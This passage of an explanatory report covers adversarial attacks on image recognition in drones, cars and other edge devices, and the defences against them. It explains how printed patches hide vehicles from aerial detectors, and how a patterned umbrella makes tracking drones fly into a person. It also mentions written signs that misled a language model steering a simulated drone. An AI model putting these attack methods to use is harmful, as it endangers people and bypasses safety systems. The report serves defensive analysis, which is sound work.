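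For the printed test, Shrestha and colleagues applied decals to two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that gave the same view as a drone above a full-size vehicle. The detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in all 21 pairs of photographs that fell within the simulated range of heights, and the decal never hid it. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^21. The highest *p* for which this chance is still at least 5% is:

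1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

This upper limit of 13.3% is above the 12.1% that the researchers found in simulation for near-vertical views, so it doesn't rule that rate out. If the true rate were 12.1%, about one in 15 sets of 21 trials would still consist entirely of failures. Three more failures in a row would have brought the limit below 12.1%.

The 13.3% upper limit is probably too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions and several were near-repeats. Counting each position as one independent trial raises the limit to about 35%. The researchers also excluded a closer photograph in which one pattern succeeded, because its equivalent height was below the simulated range. They warn against applying their limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

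| Printed test | Attack | What the camera saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | White-box, computed for the places used in the test | Three cars from 40 and 60 metres | Confidence fell by 25% to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | White-box and transferred, computed from other aerial or satellite pictures | One Jeep, mostly from about 120 metres | No working patch in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | White-box, computed in a simulated city | Two model vehicles, equivalent to about 21 to 49 metres | No success in 21 pairs |

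These results can all be true, because Du and colleagues gave the attacker the most favourable conditions and counted any loss of confidence, while the other two studies moved the pattern to a new setting and looked for a visible failure. *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack that transferred well between several aerial detectors, so success may not always require the target's parameters. But the simulated 12.1% implies that the detector still finds the vehicle about seven times in eight. If three passes by a drone were independent, such a pattern would hide the vehicle on all three about once in 560 attempts.

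### RAND's case against worrying too much

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that many attacks designed to hide objects are infeasible in military operations. An attacker would need to know too much about the target system and find a practical way to put an adversarial pattern in front of it. The report was published by RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the US armed forces. Cheaper methods often work better. For example, a tarpaulin can hide a vehicle from both an image detector and its operator.

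All five of the desert experiment's researchers also worked on the RAND report, so the agreement between the two adds less confidence than agreement between separate teams would.

The argument about cost is still strong, and it doesn't depend on the Jeep. A calculated pattern has to work better than camouflage that armies already own and know how to use. Unlike a net, a brightly printed panel on a vehicle may also attract the attention of the person watching the video. The pattern makes most sense where no person is watching, or where covering the object would look suspicious.

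The argument about knowledge is weaker, because in a long war with thousands of similar drones, an army could recover many crashed units and test patterns against them. RAND seems to recognise this, since it advises the US Department of Defense to assess how leaked knowledge about a model would affect an attack. Frequent model updates would help the drones' operators, because a pattern computed for last month's model may fail against this month's.

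RAND's conclusion applies only to hiding attacks, and it is that the risk is lower than academic research implies, not that there is none. An opponent could instead make a detector report vehicles that don't exist, and a few successes may be enough to waste expensive weapons. As a further protection, RAND recommends combining different sensors and image resolutions. There is no obvious reason why a printed pattern that confuses a colour camera would also confuse a thermal one, which detects the heat of the engine.

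### How a pattern draws a tracking drone closer

The evidence is stronger for drones that follow one object. Xie and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, developed an attack on the tracker that affects the drone's flight. A shorter version of their study has appeared, or is due to appear, at NDSS 2026, a computer security conference.

A tracker receives a reference picture of the person at the start and then draws a box around the best match in every new frame. Most such drones don't measure the distance to the person directly. They use the size of the box, which follows the same rule as any photograph:

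size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance.

If the box around the person shrinks, the software infers that the person is moving away and flies the drone forward until the box returns to its original size. The attack exploits this correction with an umbrella that has a calculated pattern on it. When the person being followed opens the umbrella, the tracker draws its box around a small part of the pattern instead of the whole person.

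Suppose the person appears 100 pixels tall from 12 metres away, and the false box is 50 pixels tall. A person who looked half as tall would be 24 metres away, so the drone flies closer. As it approaches, everything in the picture grows, including the part of the pattern inside the box. The box reaches 100 pixels again at 6 metres, and the drone stops there:

final distance = starting distance × false box height / true height.

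Shrinking the tracker's box to a fixed fraction of the person's height can't easily cause a collision, because the box would have to start only 4 pixels tall to bring the drone from 12 metres to half a metre. The researchers therefore computed patterns that make the tracker settle on a smaller and smaller part of them as the drone approaches and its camera picks up more detail. The box never regains its original size, so the drone keeps approaching.

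The first tests were white-box, on four research trackers, with the same person and place used to compute the patterns. For safety, the drone did not fly. An operator carried it forward by hand from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres, until the tracker's box matched its original size. The improved patterns, used against two of the trackers, brought the drone to within half a metre every time. The simpler patterns never did so on any of the four trackers.

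This collision result is the important part of the study's 100% success rate. The researchers also report 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, but a drone that starts 6 metres away is already in range. If the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven runs met that goal before the attack began.

Xie and colleagues then made ten flights with each of three consumer drones whose software they could not inspect. The larger DJI model started 12 metres from the person, and the two smaller drones follow at about 2 metres by default.

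| Drone | Came within 9 metres | Came within 6 metres | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | Already closer at the start | Already closer at the start | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | Already closer at the start | Already closer at the start | 80% |

With ten flights, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The results don't include flights with a plain umbrella, which might also have confused the drones a little. But a recording of the controller's screen during one DJI flight showed the box shrinking to a small part of the pattern while the drone moved forward and down, as the explanation predicts. The researchers also caught the DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net gun after an attack, and reported the weakness to the makers.

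Only one of the printed patterns worked on the commercial drones, a simpler one made without the progressive shrinking that had produced the perfect white-box result. It had also transferred best between the research trackers, though even there it met the researchers' strict test in only 18% of cases on average. That test averages over many thresholds for each frame, while an attack in flight can succeed through a series of partial errors that each bring the drone a little closer. Measuring single frames may therefore have understated the strength of this attack, although it overstated that of the road-sign attacks.

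The results apply most directly to police and security drones that follow people at short range. They would matter less for an attack drone in its final approach, because it is already trying to reach its target and drawing it closer would not protect the target. An effective defence would have to move the tracker's box to a different object or make the tracker lose the target completely, which this study did not attempt. The written signs in the CHAI tests also changed where a simulated drone went, but they did so by misleading a large model that reads language, rather than a compact tracker.

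### Decoys, tyres and drones in current wars

The war in Ukraine has produced the most public reporting on drones that recognise targets themselves. Xie and colleagues cite a March 2024 Forbes article on Ukraine's introduction of target-seeking drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These estimates don't come from controlled trials, and developers and military units have reasons to make their equipment look good. But they explain why both sides want recognition to run on the drone, where jamming can't interrupt it.

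Reports of successful deception mostly involve much older methods. In August 2022 the Washington Post reported that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers. According to Ukrainian officials, Russian drones spotted the copies and passed on their positions, and the copies drew at least ten cruise missiles. They had the same effect as an appearing attack, but they fool people because they look like launchers, and would probably fool a well-trained network for the same reason. It is not clear from the report whether a network was involved.

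Russia's use of car tyres on bombers comes closer to a deliberate attack on image recognition. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed aircraft with tyres spread over their wings. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to identify an aircraft, but she gave no success rate. Commentators had also suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small explosives.

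If Moore's explanation is right, the tyres were an adversarial example made without any calculation. Developers could weaken this defence by adding pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to the training data. It also does little against a human pilot. After Ukrainian drones attacked Russian air bases in June 2025, Ukraine's security service released video that showed tyres on some of the aircraft the drones had reached.

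Ordinary deception, such as smoke, nets and dummy vehicles, can fool people as well as software, while an adversarial pattern misleads only the software. Checking whether a person would misread the same image is therefore a useful way to tell the two apart. As with altered medical scans, human review helps mainly against changes that only the software misreads.

Hartnett, Shrestha, Xie and their colleagues cite no confirmed use in combat of a pattern calculated to deceive image recognition. As with cars, this is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A drone that destroys itself on impact may leave no record of the images its network processed, and an army that had found a working pattern would have good reason to keep it secret.

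### What military test programmes have made public

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack, because researchers kept breaking defences that were each built against one specific attack. It also wanted realistic ways to test defences.

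GARD's most visible public results are tools and data, including Armory, a program for running the same attacks against different defences, and APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places. The programme also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patches. These resources let outsiders compare defences under the same conditions, which much of the earlier research had not done. They don't show how well a particular military drone resists an attack.

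DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme, presented in 2025, aims to build a team that attacks the military's own AI systems before an enemy does. It targets ground and air vehicles close to deployment, using methods that include printed patches, corrupted training data and model theft. This follows the same logic as the tests on commercial cars. DARPA's public descriptions of SABER give no success rates.

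Armed forces have good reasons for withholding such figures, since a list of working attacks would help an enemy. But the secrecy means outsiders generally don't know which network a drone runs, what confidence it requires, which other sensors it uses, or how often it marks a civilian vehicle in ordinary use. They also can't tell whether an operator has several minutes to check a target or a second or two. Even if a government truthfully says that a person approves every strike, the public wouldn't know how often that person rejects what the software has marked.

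## Defences that fit on small devices, and what they cost

A defence on an edge device has to share memory, battery and time with the network it protects. Tsiatsikas and colleagues found a lack of on-device defences against adversarial inputs. Several papers from 2026 address this gap, but their results depend heavily on whether the attack was designed with the defence in mind. Testing with an adversarial patch computed years earlier doesn't show whether a new defence would stop an attacker who buys the device, studies the defence and plans around it. The most informative tests therefore use adaptive attacks, which researchers design to overcome the specific defence being tested.

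### Training on attacked pictures

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right labels for the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal this way:

choose the parameters that minimise the average, over all training pictures, of the largest *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*) that any permitted change *d* can cause.

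For each batch of pictures, the developer runs PGD to find harmful changes and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered pictures. With seven PGD steps, each batch needs eight gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eight times as long. The finished network is no larger or slower than an ordinary one of the same design.

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) calls adversarial training impractical for edge devices because it requires so much computation. But most of that computation happens on the developer's servers. Tsiatsikas and colleagues cite a survey of microcontrollers that includes adversarial training among the few defences such chips can use.

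RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also records the results of stronger attacks. The table gives leading results against image changes too faint to notice easily. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the ranked networks with ordinary networks of the same design.

| Pictures | Limit per colour value | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack | Average clean accuracy lost |
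|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.9 points |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

Even the best network for ten classes mislabels about a quarter of the pictures under attack. The ImageNet figure is probably too high, because it comes from AutoAttack alone. The network behind it uses an add-on called MeanSparse, which appeared to raise accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 75.3% on the ten-class test. An attack adapted to MeanSparse then reduced that accuracy to 73.1%, erasing the gain. Similarly, on the RobustBench ranking for 100 classes, an adapted attack reduced MeanSparse's score from 44.8% to 42.3%, slightly below the leader's.

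The leading networks are also far too big for most edge devices. The leading ten-class network has 94 layers, and its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic pictures. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a large Swin-L network ranks first on ImageNet, while ConvNeXt-T, one of the smaller networks in its family, ranks 16th. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) raised an earlier ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points with a giant network and a huge collection of web pictures.

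Small networks gain less. An older copy of the ten-class ranking, on a web page titled *Initial Query*, lists an 18-layer network with 87.4% accuracy on clean pictures and 58.5% under attack. The second figure is about 15 points below the current leader's, but much better than that of an undefended network, whose accuracy PGD can reduce to zero. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) added a component to another 18-layer network and improved its combined score against several attacks by 4.99%, with a modest loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

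Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. Training with a limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel covers faint changes to the whole picture, but not a sticker, which can turn a black pixel white. Developers can train on patches instead, though this is difficult for detectors. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried adversarial training with fewer than 800 aerial pictures and found that it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting. They also cite an earlier method for detectors that lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 36%.

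### Finding a patch and removing it

Another approach leaves the network alone and cleans the picture first. PatchBlock, the filter that Chattopadhyay and colleagues developed, divides each picture into overlapping squares 50 pixels wide. It measures how closely the pixel values in each square are related to those in neighbouring squares, a quantity called mutual information:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = sum over all pairs of values of *p*(*x*, *y*) × log[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))].

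Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often two values occur together, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each occurs overall. If the squares are unrelated, *p*(*x*, *y*) equals *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. Adversarial patches usually give an abnormally high sum.

The filter then looks for outliers by repeatedly splitting the squares into groups. A square unlike the others ends up alone after only a few splits. PatchBlock rebuilds the suspicious squares from their main patterns, keeping 85% to 90% of the information. This rebuilding usually weakens the patch.

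The paper's headline claim that the filter recovers up to 77% of accuracy comes from a large image classifier. Pasting Brown and colleagues' printed-sticker attack into image files cut the classifier's accuracy from 83.9% to zero, and the filter raised it to 77.9%. On a different network, ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 79.5% to 3.0% and recovered to 68.7%. The paper says the filter does little harm to clean pictures, but its tables don't show accuracy on those pictures after filtering.

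The filter also countered the patch that Thys and colleagues had designed to hide people. On one set of photographs, the patch lowered the detector's score from 100% to 14.3%, and the filter raised it to 92.9%. These values match 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The paper also reports accuracy before the filter and average precision after it, which are different measures.

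Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. If one pass through the network takes 25 milliseconds, only 8 remain for a defence. The table shows how long PatchBlock took per picture on a laptop and on two Jetson boards.

| Device | One pass through ResNet-50 | PatchBlock, classifying a picture | PatchBlock, finding people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 18 ms | 74 ms | 326 ms |
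| Jetson Orin | 61 ms | 204 ms | 782 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 72 ms | 318 ms | 1,384 ms |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider these times workable because the filter runs on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the network. Working in parallel lets the device handle more frames, but each frame still has to wait to be filtered. A car at 30 mph travels 18.6 metres in 1,384 milliseconds. The filter is much better suited to a fixed camera that checks a doorway every few seconds. A faster device could also filter only one frame in ten, since a printed patch normally stays in view for more than ten frames.

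On the laptop, the filter also used 15.8 joules of energy per batch, compared with 48.9 for a rival called Jedi. If a batch holds two to four pictures, as in the paper's timing tests, filtering three pictures a second would take about 12 to 24 watts, which would noticeably drain a small drone's battery.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but they tested only patches made with methods published between 2017 and 2019. None of these patches was designed to get past PatchBlock. An adaptive attacker could compute a patch while penalising any square whose mutual information stands out, much as earlier researchers penalised colours they could not print.

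Tests by Wang, Lau and colleagues suggest this could work. They tried PAD, another filter that uses mutual information, against smooth patches on car roofs. With PAD, the detector's average confidence was 0.94 on clean pictures and 0.48 on pictures with a patch computed for a different model. In one example with two patched cars, the filter found and removed only one patch, and the detector missed both cars. PatchBlock might do better, but its paper doesn't show whether it would.

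### What a certificate promises

Certified defences try to prove that, for a given picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. PatchCleanser, a certified defence for classifiers, does this by covering parts of the picture.

Suppose the device has 36 masks, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. The device applies each mask to the picture separately and runs the network on the 36 results. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer. Otherwise, it goes back to each mask that gave a minority answer, adds every mask in turn as a second cover, and runs the network again. It accepts a minority answer only if all the second-round answers for that mask match it, and otherwise keeps the majority answer.

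To issue a certificate, the developer tests a clean picture with every single mask and every pair of masks:

36 + (36 × 35) / 2 = 666 versions.

If the network correctly labels the clean image under every pair of masks, no patch that fits under one mask can make the device give a wrong answer. When the first mask covers the patch, it removes everything the attacker added, so the network's label is correct and stays correct under any second mask. When the first mask leaves the patch visible, the network may give a wrong label, but adding the mask that covers the patch corrects it, so the wrong label fails the second round.

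The certificate doesn't apply to a larger patch, or to two patches too far apart for one mask to cover. It also doesn't apply to pictures that fail the 666 tests, for example because a mask hides the only part of an object that identifies it. A network can also misclassify a picture that hasn't been attacked.

At 25 milliseconds per pass, 36 passes take 900 milliseconds. In that time, a camera delivers 27 frames and a car at 30 mph travels 12 metres. If the answers disagree, the second round takes at least another 900 milliseconds. A powerful graphics processor can work on several masked pictures at once, but a small device often has no spare capacity to do this. Certification is more realistic for a medical photograph or a door lock, where a second's delay rarely matters.

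*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists best results of 97.5% for PatchCleanser and 92.9% for PatchGuard, an earlier certified defence, on a test with ten classes. It is unclear from the table whether these figures are for clean, attacked or certified pictures. In the PatchBlock paper, PatchGuard reaches only 31.0% accuracy under attack on the full ImageNet test, compared with 68.7% for PatchBlock. That comparison favours PatchBlock because it covers one known attack and leaves out the protection a certificate gives against untried attacks.

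Certificates are rarer for object detectors. Wang, Lau and colleagues report that several patches or one large patch can defeat ObjectSeeker, a certified detector. They also rule out randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers for many noisy copies of a picture, because it needs thousands of passes per frame and protects only against faint changes.

### Training an aerial detector with few pictures

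Wang, Lau and colleagues designed ARMOR for drone operators who have only a few hundred labelled pictures of the place they watch. It changes the training and adds no work on the device. The developer first trains the detector on ordinary pictures, then on pictures with everything except the cars blacked out and a square of random pixels on each car. This teaches the detector to rely on the car itself and ignore a patch on its roof. The last stage mixes ordinary pictures back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out scenes tends to report any visible background as a car.

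The researchers used 780 pictures of a street for training and 63 for testing. They computed some patches on a different model and printed some of these. They computed other patches with full knowledge of ARMOR. The table gives the detector's average confidence that a real car was there. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50.

| Scene and patch | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
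| Street, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street, transferred patch | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street, patch designed against the detector | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street, printed transferred patch | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Car park from a drone, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Car park from a drone, patch designed against the detector | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Motion blur, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed transferred patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

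The adaptive tests make this stronger evidence than PatchBlock's. The researchers also varied the attack in five ways, and the most effective version reduced ARMOR's average confidence on the street to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. Even with an average of 0.62, the detector can still miss cars. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.20, so if they followed a bell curve, about 27% of the cars would score below 0.50.

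Comparing confidence scores may also overstate ARMOR's advantage. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks real cars above false detections, whatever the threshold. It was 0.95 with ordinary training and 0.97 with ARMOR when each detector faced the patches designed against it. An operator watching this street could therefore have found nearly all the cars with the ordinary detector by lowering its threshold. This might not work in a busier scene, where more objects resemble cars.

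The biggest drawback is with motion blur, which lowered ARMOR's confidence in cars without a patch to 0.65. Drones often produce blurred pictures, so an operator would need to check how many cars the detector misses in them even without an attack.

Wang, Lau and colleagues also tried a 5 MB detector, small enough for many edge devices. With ordinary training, a transferred patch lowered the detector's confidence from 0.66 to 0.55. With ARMOR, its confidence under the patch was 0.68. This shows little about protection on small devices, because even the ordinarily trained detector stayed above the threshold. They did not report testing the small detector against a patch designed for it.

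### Detecting an attack from power use

A chip's power use can help a thief copy a model, but it can also reveal adversarial examples. These images usually produce unusual values inside the network, which slightly change how much power the chip draws. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) used this effect to detect these images on two microcontrollers.

Before using the device, its owner records its power use for about 100 ordinary pictures of each class. One recording from each class becomes the template, and the others show how much normal recordings differ from it. When the network later labels a new picture, AdvScan compares the power use while the last layer runs with the template for that label. It raises an alarm if the difference is so large that fewer than one in 100,000 ordinary pictures would produce it. The owner doesn't need access to the model's parameters, which helps companies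 that buy their recognition software.

In 318,400 tests on three small networks, two for recognising images and one for spoken words, AdvScan missed 40 adversarial inputs and raised no false alarms. Running the check on the same chip raised the total time from about 1 millisecond to 2.6, well within a 33-millisecond budget. Sending the measurements to a second chip for analysis raised the total to between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

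The test produced no false alarms, but it was too small to show that they would be rare in use. The published detection rate implies that roughly 68,000 of the inputs were clean, about as many as a camera produces in 38 minutes at 30 frames a second. The true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 23,000, or nearly five an hour at that frame rate.

A camera at this speed produces 108,000 frames an hour, so even rare errors add up. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of frames raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, while one that wrongly flags one frame in a million raises about one every nine hours. Suppose a car drives for an hour a day and passes one altered sign a year, which stays in view for two seconds, or 60 frames. Over that year, the first detector would raise about 394,000 false alarms and the second about 39, compared with at most 60 correct ones from either. A driver would soon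 learn to ignore the first detector, even if it caught every attack.

Paul and Zuzak also tested AdvScan against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker started with a strong change to the picture and weakened it until the alarm stopped. In 500 runs for each attack method, the network always gave the right answer again by the time the alarm stopped. But this attacker never tried to disguise the change's effect on the chip. A more capable one could look for a picture that gets the wrong label and also produces last-layer values typical of that label, which might make the power use look normal.

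The researchers fed the altered inputs directly to the chips, so printed patches and camera images remain untested. Temperature, ageing and faulty hardware can also change power use. Paul and Zuzak recommend taking new reference measurements periodically and whenever the model changes, which would be laborious for a large fleet.

### Comparing sensors and successive frames

A device can also check the network's answer against other information. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, such as a camera, radar and lidar, before the system decides. How much it helps depends on what the system does when the sensors disagree. As an invented example, suppose one attack hides an obstacle from the camera 80% of the time, and a similar attack makes the camera report a false one 80% of the time. The radar independently misses 5% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of cases.

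| Rule | Real obstacles missed | False obstacles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the camera alone | 80% | 80% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 4% | 80% |
| Brake only if both report it | 81% | 0.8% |

Neither way of combining the sensors protects against both attacks. A manufacturer can reduce this trade-off, for example by programming the vehicle to slow down when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake hard only when both do. The percentages are based on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, but an attacker can make both fail at once by sending false signals to the lidar while disturbing the camera. Fog can also affect both.

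Many systems use a neural network to combine the sensor data, so there may be no simple rule to inspect. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, warn that this fusion can amplify a camera's mistake and pass it on to steering and braking. This could happen if the network learned to rely more on the camera than on the other sensors. They also point out that Tesla deliberately leaves out radar and lidar, so neither can check its cameras' output.

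Checks across time compare each frame with earlier ones. A real pedestrian doesn't vanish for two frames and return, and a stationary sign should grow steadily as the car approaches. These checks work well against flickering light or a patch that works only from certain angles. Waiting for several flagged frames in a row can also reduce false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of frames and the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags any given three frames in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million. But neighbouring frames look alike, so one odd reflection may well trigger all three.

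Waiting for five frames at 30 frames a second also takes 167 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 2.2 metres. This delay is usually acceptable for recognising a sign, but less so for detecting a child running into the road.

Comparing readings over time offers little protection when the false reading is steady. A well-made false sign looks the same in every frame, and a car that remembers signs can retain the mistake. The umbrella pattern that drew drones closer changed the tracker's box gradually, much as if the person were walking away, so a check for sudden jumps could miss it. A better check would compare changes in the box with the drone's own movement. If the drone has flown three metres towards someone who is standing still, the person should look larger. The software would still have to rule out the possibility that the person is moving away just as fast.

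### Protecting the files and the chip

Ordinary computer security protects the model against copying and tampering. The maker signs each update by calculating a short code from the file and encrypting that code with a secret key. The device checks this signature with the matching public key and rejects the file if even one bit has changed. It should also reject older versions, or an attacker could reinstall a genuine update with a known flaw.

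Secure start-up applies the same check every time the device switches on. A small program that nobody can rewrite checks the next program before running it, and that program checks the one after it, until the chain reaches the model file. This doesn't detect bits that flip later unless the device repeats the check. If a device can check 500 MB a second, checking a 25 MB model takes 50 milliseconds, and the device can spread that work over many frames.

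Encryption protects a model only until the device decrypts it. Protected execution is meant to keep the model safe after that by running it in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory other programs, including the operating system, can't read. This memory is often small, and the environment may not include the graphics processor, so a developer may be able to protect only part of the network. Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that many studies have found ways around such isolation.

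| Measure | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | A forged or altered update | A backdoor in the model before the maker signs it, or a stolen key |
| Secure start-up | An edited program or model file | Bits that flip in memory after the check |
| Encrypted model file | Copying the model from a storage chip or update | Copying it from memory while the device is using it |
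| Protected execution | Other software reading or changing the model | Leaks through power use, or flaws in the protected area |
| Several sensors | A pattern that misleads only one of them | An attack on all of them, or on signs only the camera can read |
| Checks across time | Brief or erratic false readings | A false reading that stays steady or changes plausibly |

The cheapest devices can't run all of these defences. The survey of microcontrollers cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues found encrypted connections and masking too demanding for such chips. Masking mixes the numbers in a calculation with random ones so that power use reveals less. Secure start-up and locks that stop outsiders from reading the chip's memory remain practical. A doorbell camera can therefore resist a forged update reasonably well but still leak information to somebody who measures its power use.

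### What the device should do when in doubt

Detecting an attack doesn't identify what is in front of the device. AdvScan, for example, can reject the label "speed limit 45" but can't replace it with "stop". The device therefore needs a safe response that doesn't depend on the suspect label. Disagreement between sensors, or between a sensor and a map, is usually a better trigger for that response than the network's own confidence, which often stays high during an attack.

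The right response to an uncertain result depends on the task. A car that can't read a sign could keep to the lower of the two possible speed limits and alert the driver. A drone could hover or return to its starting point, although hovering over enemy-held territory may lose the aircraft. A portable microscope could prompt its operator to take another picture and then to send the sample to a laboratory. An armed drone that can't identify its target with confidence should not attack, which protects civilians but also gives the enemy a reason to make identification harder.

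Handing control to a person works only if that person has time to take over. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in that time. The car must therefore be able to slow down safely by itself, gently enough for the traffic behind to react.

False alarms limit how drastically a car can respond. It can't brake hard 1,080 times an hour, and even one unnecessary emergency stop every nine hours would endanger the drivers behind it. Briefly asking for the driver's attention causes less harm, so a manufacturer can allow it more often.

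An attacker can also trigger the safe response on purpose. Someone who can't make a delivery robot misread a sign may still be able to stop it by showing it a pattern that always raises the alarm. The attack achieves less if the robot can back away, choose another route or ask a remote operator for help, rather than wait until somebody removes the pattern.

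## What laws and standards require, and what they leave out

Makers choose which of these defences to fit, within legal limits. The law sets out what they must show before selling a device and what they must do when someone later finds a weakness. Cars, medical devices and weapons have separate rules, most of which cover computer intrusion more clearly than images that mislead the recognition system.

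### What a car maker must show

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a maker can't sell a new type of car until a government authority has approved it. The main security text is *UN Regulation No. 155* (UNECE, 2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. The maker first needs a certificate, renewed at least every three years, showing that it has proper processes for finding and handling threats. For each type of car, it must then carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", protect the car against the risks it finds and test that protection.

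The authority checks the documents and also tests a vehicle, either alone or with the maker. It can't test everything, so it tests a sample, mainly the risks the maker rated as high. It must refuse approval if the maker did too little testing or supplied too little information.

The maker's own risk assessment largely determines whether anyone tests a car with an altered road sign. Regulation 155 sets no pass mark for such a test. Each authority chooses its own minimum performance levels and shares them with other authorities through a secure database. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to ISO 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity.

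The United States doesn't apply these UN rules. Carmakers there certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and no federal standard requires them to test sign recognition under attack.

### Whether an altered sign counts as a cyber threat

Regulation 155 includes a list of threats that every risk assessment must cover. The list doesn't mention adversarial examples or altered road signs, but two entries are related. One is interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors", which could include the infrared and pulsed light attacks on cameras. The other is manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The regulation's example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. Like a sticker on a road sign, the magnet causes a false reading without anyone breaking into a computer. But this entry belongs to a group about physical manipulation of the car's systems,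 and someone who puts a sticker on a sign doesn't touch the car.

The listed remedies are poorly suited to a patched sign. The remedy for sensor interference is security controls on systems with remote access, and the remedy for manipulated sensor information is measures against unauthorised access. Comparing data from different sources would be more useful, but it is listed for another threat, tampering with a vehicle's monitoring systems. The maker must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find another suitable measure where the listed one isn't enough.

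The definition of cybersecurity is also open to dispute. It refers to protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A maker could argue that a sticker threatens no component because the camera works as designed. An authority could reply that sign recognition is one of the car's functions and that a sticker exploits a weakness in it. The authority's reading seems stronger, since the magnet also exploits a component that works as designed. But a maker that adopts the narrower reading may never test for sticker attacks.

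Governments can change the list fairly quickly. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, records an April 2023 proposal to improve the examples of spoofing, meaning false messages or data. All 35 countries and other parties present voted for it that June, and it took effect in January 2024. The current entry's examples include satellite navigation signals and messages between vehicles, but not road signs.

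### Approval rules for automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Its tests check, for example, whether the car stays in its lane and reacts safely when another vehicle cuts in. Regulation 157 relies on Regulation 155 for protection against attacks, so the uncertainty about altered signs applies to it too.

New cars in the EU must have intelligent speed assistance, which warns the driver or slows the car when it exceeds the speed limit. To be approved, the system must achieve a set minimum level of correct speed-limit readings during a drive on real roads. The test uses ordinary signs, so a car could pass it and still misread every sign to which an attacker has added a particular patch.

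ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It helps a maker set safety requirements for a model, choose suitable data and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker still has to decide how much error is acceptable for its own system. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO 21434, but makers need to use the two standards together, because marks on a stop sign can make a car drive through it whether an attacker or a vandal put them there.

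### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act adds

The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the EU, 2024) directly addresses attempts to deceive models. It places special duties on high-risk AI systems, including many that affect people's safety. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions to state how accurate they are.

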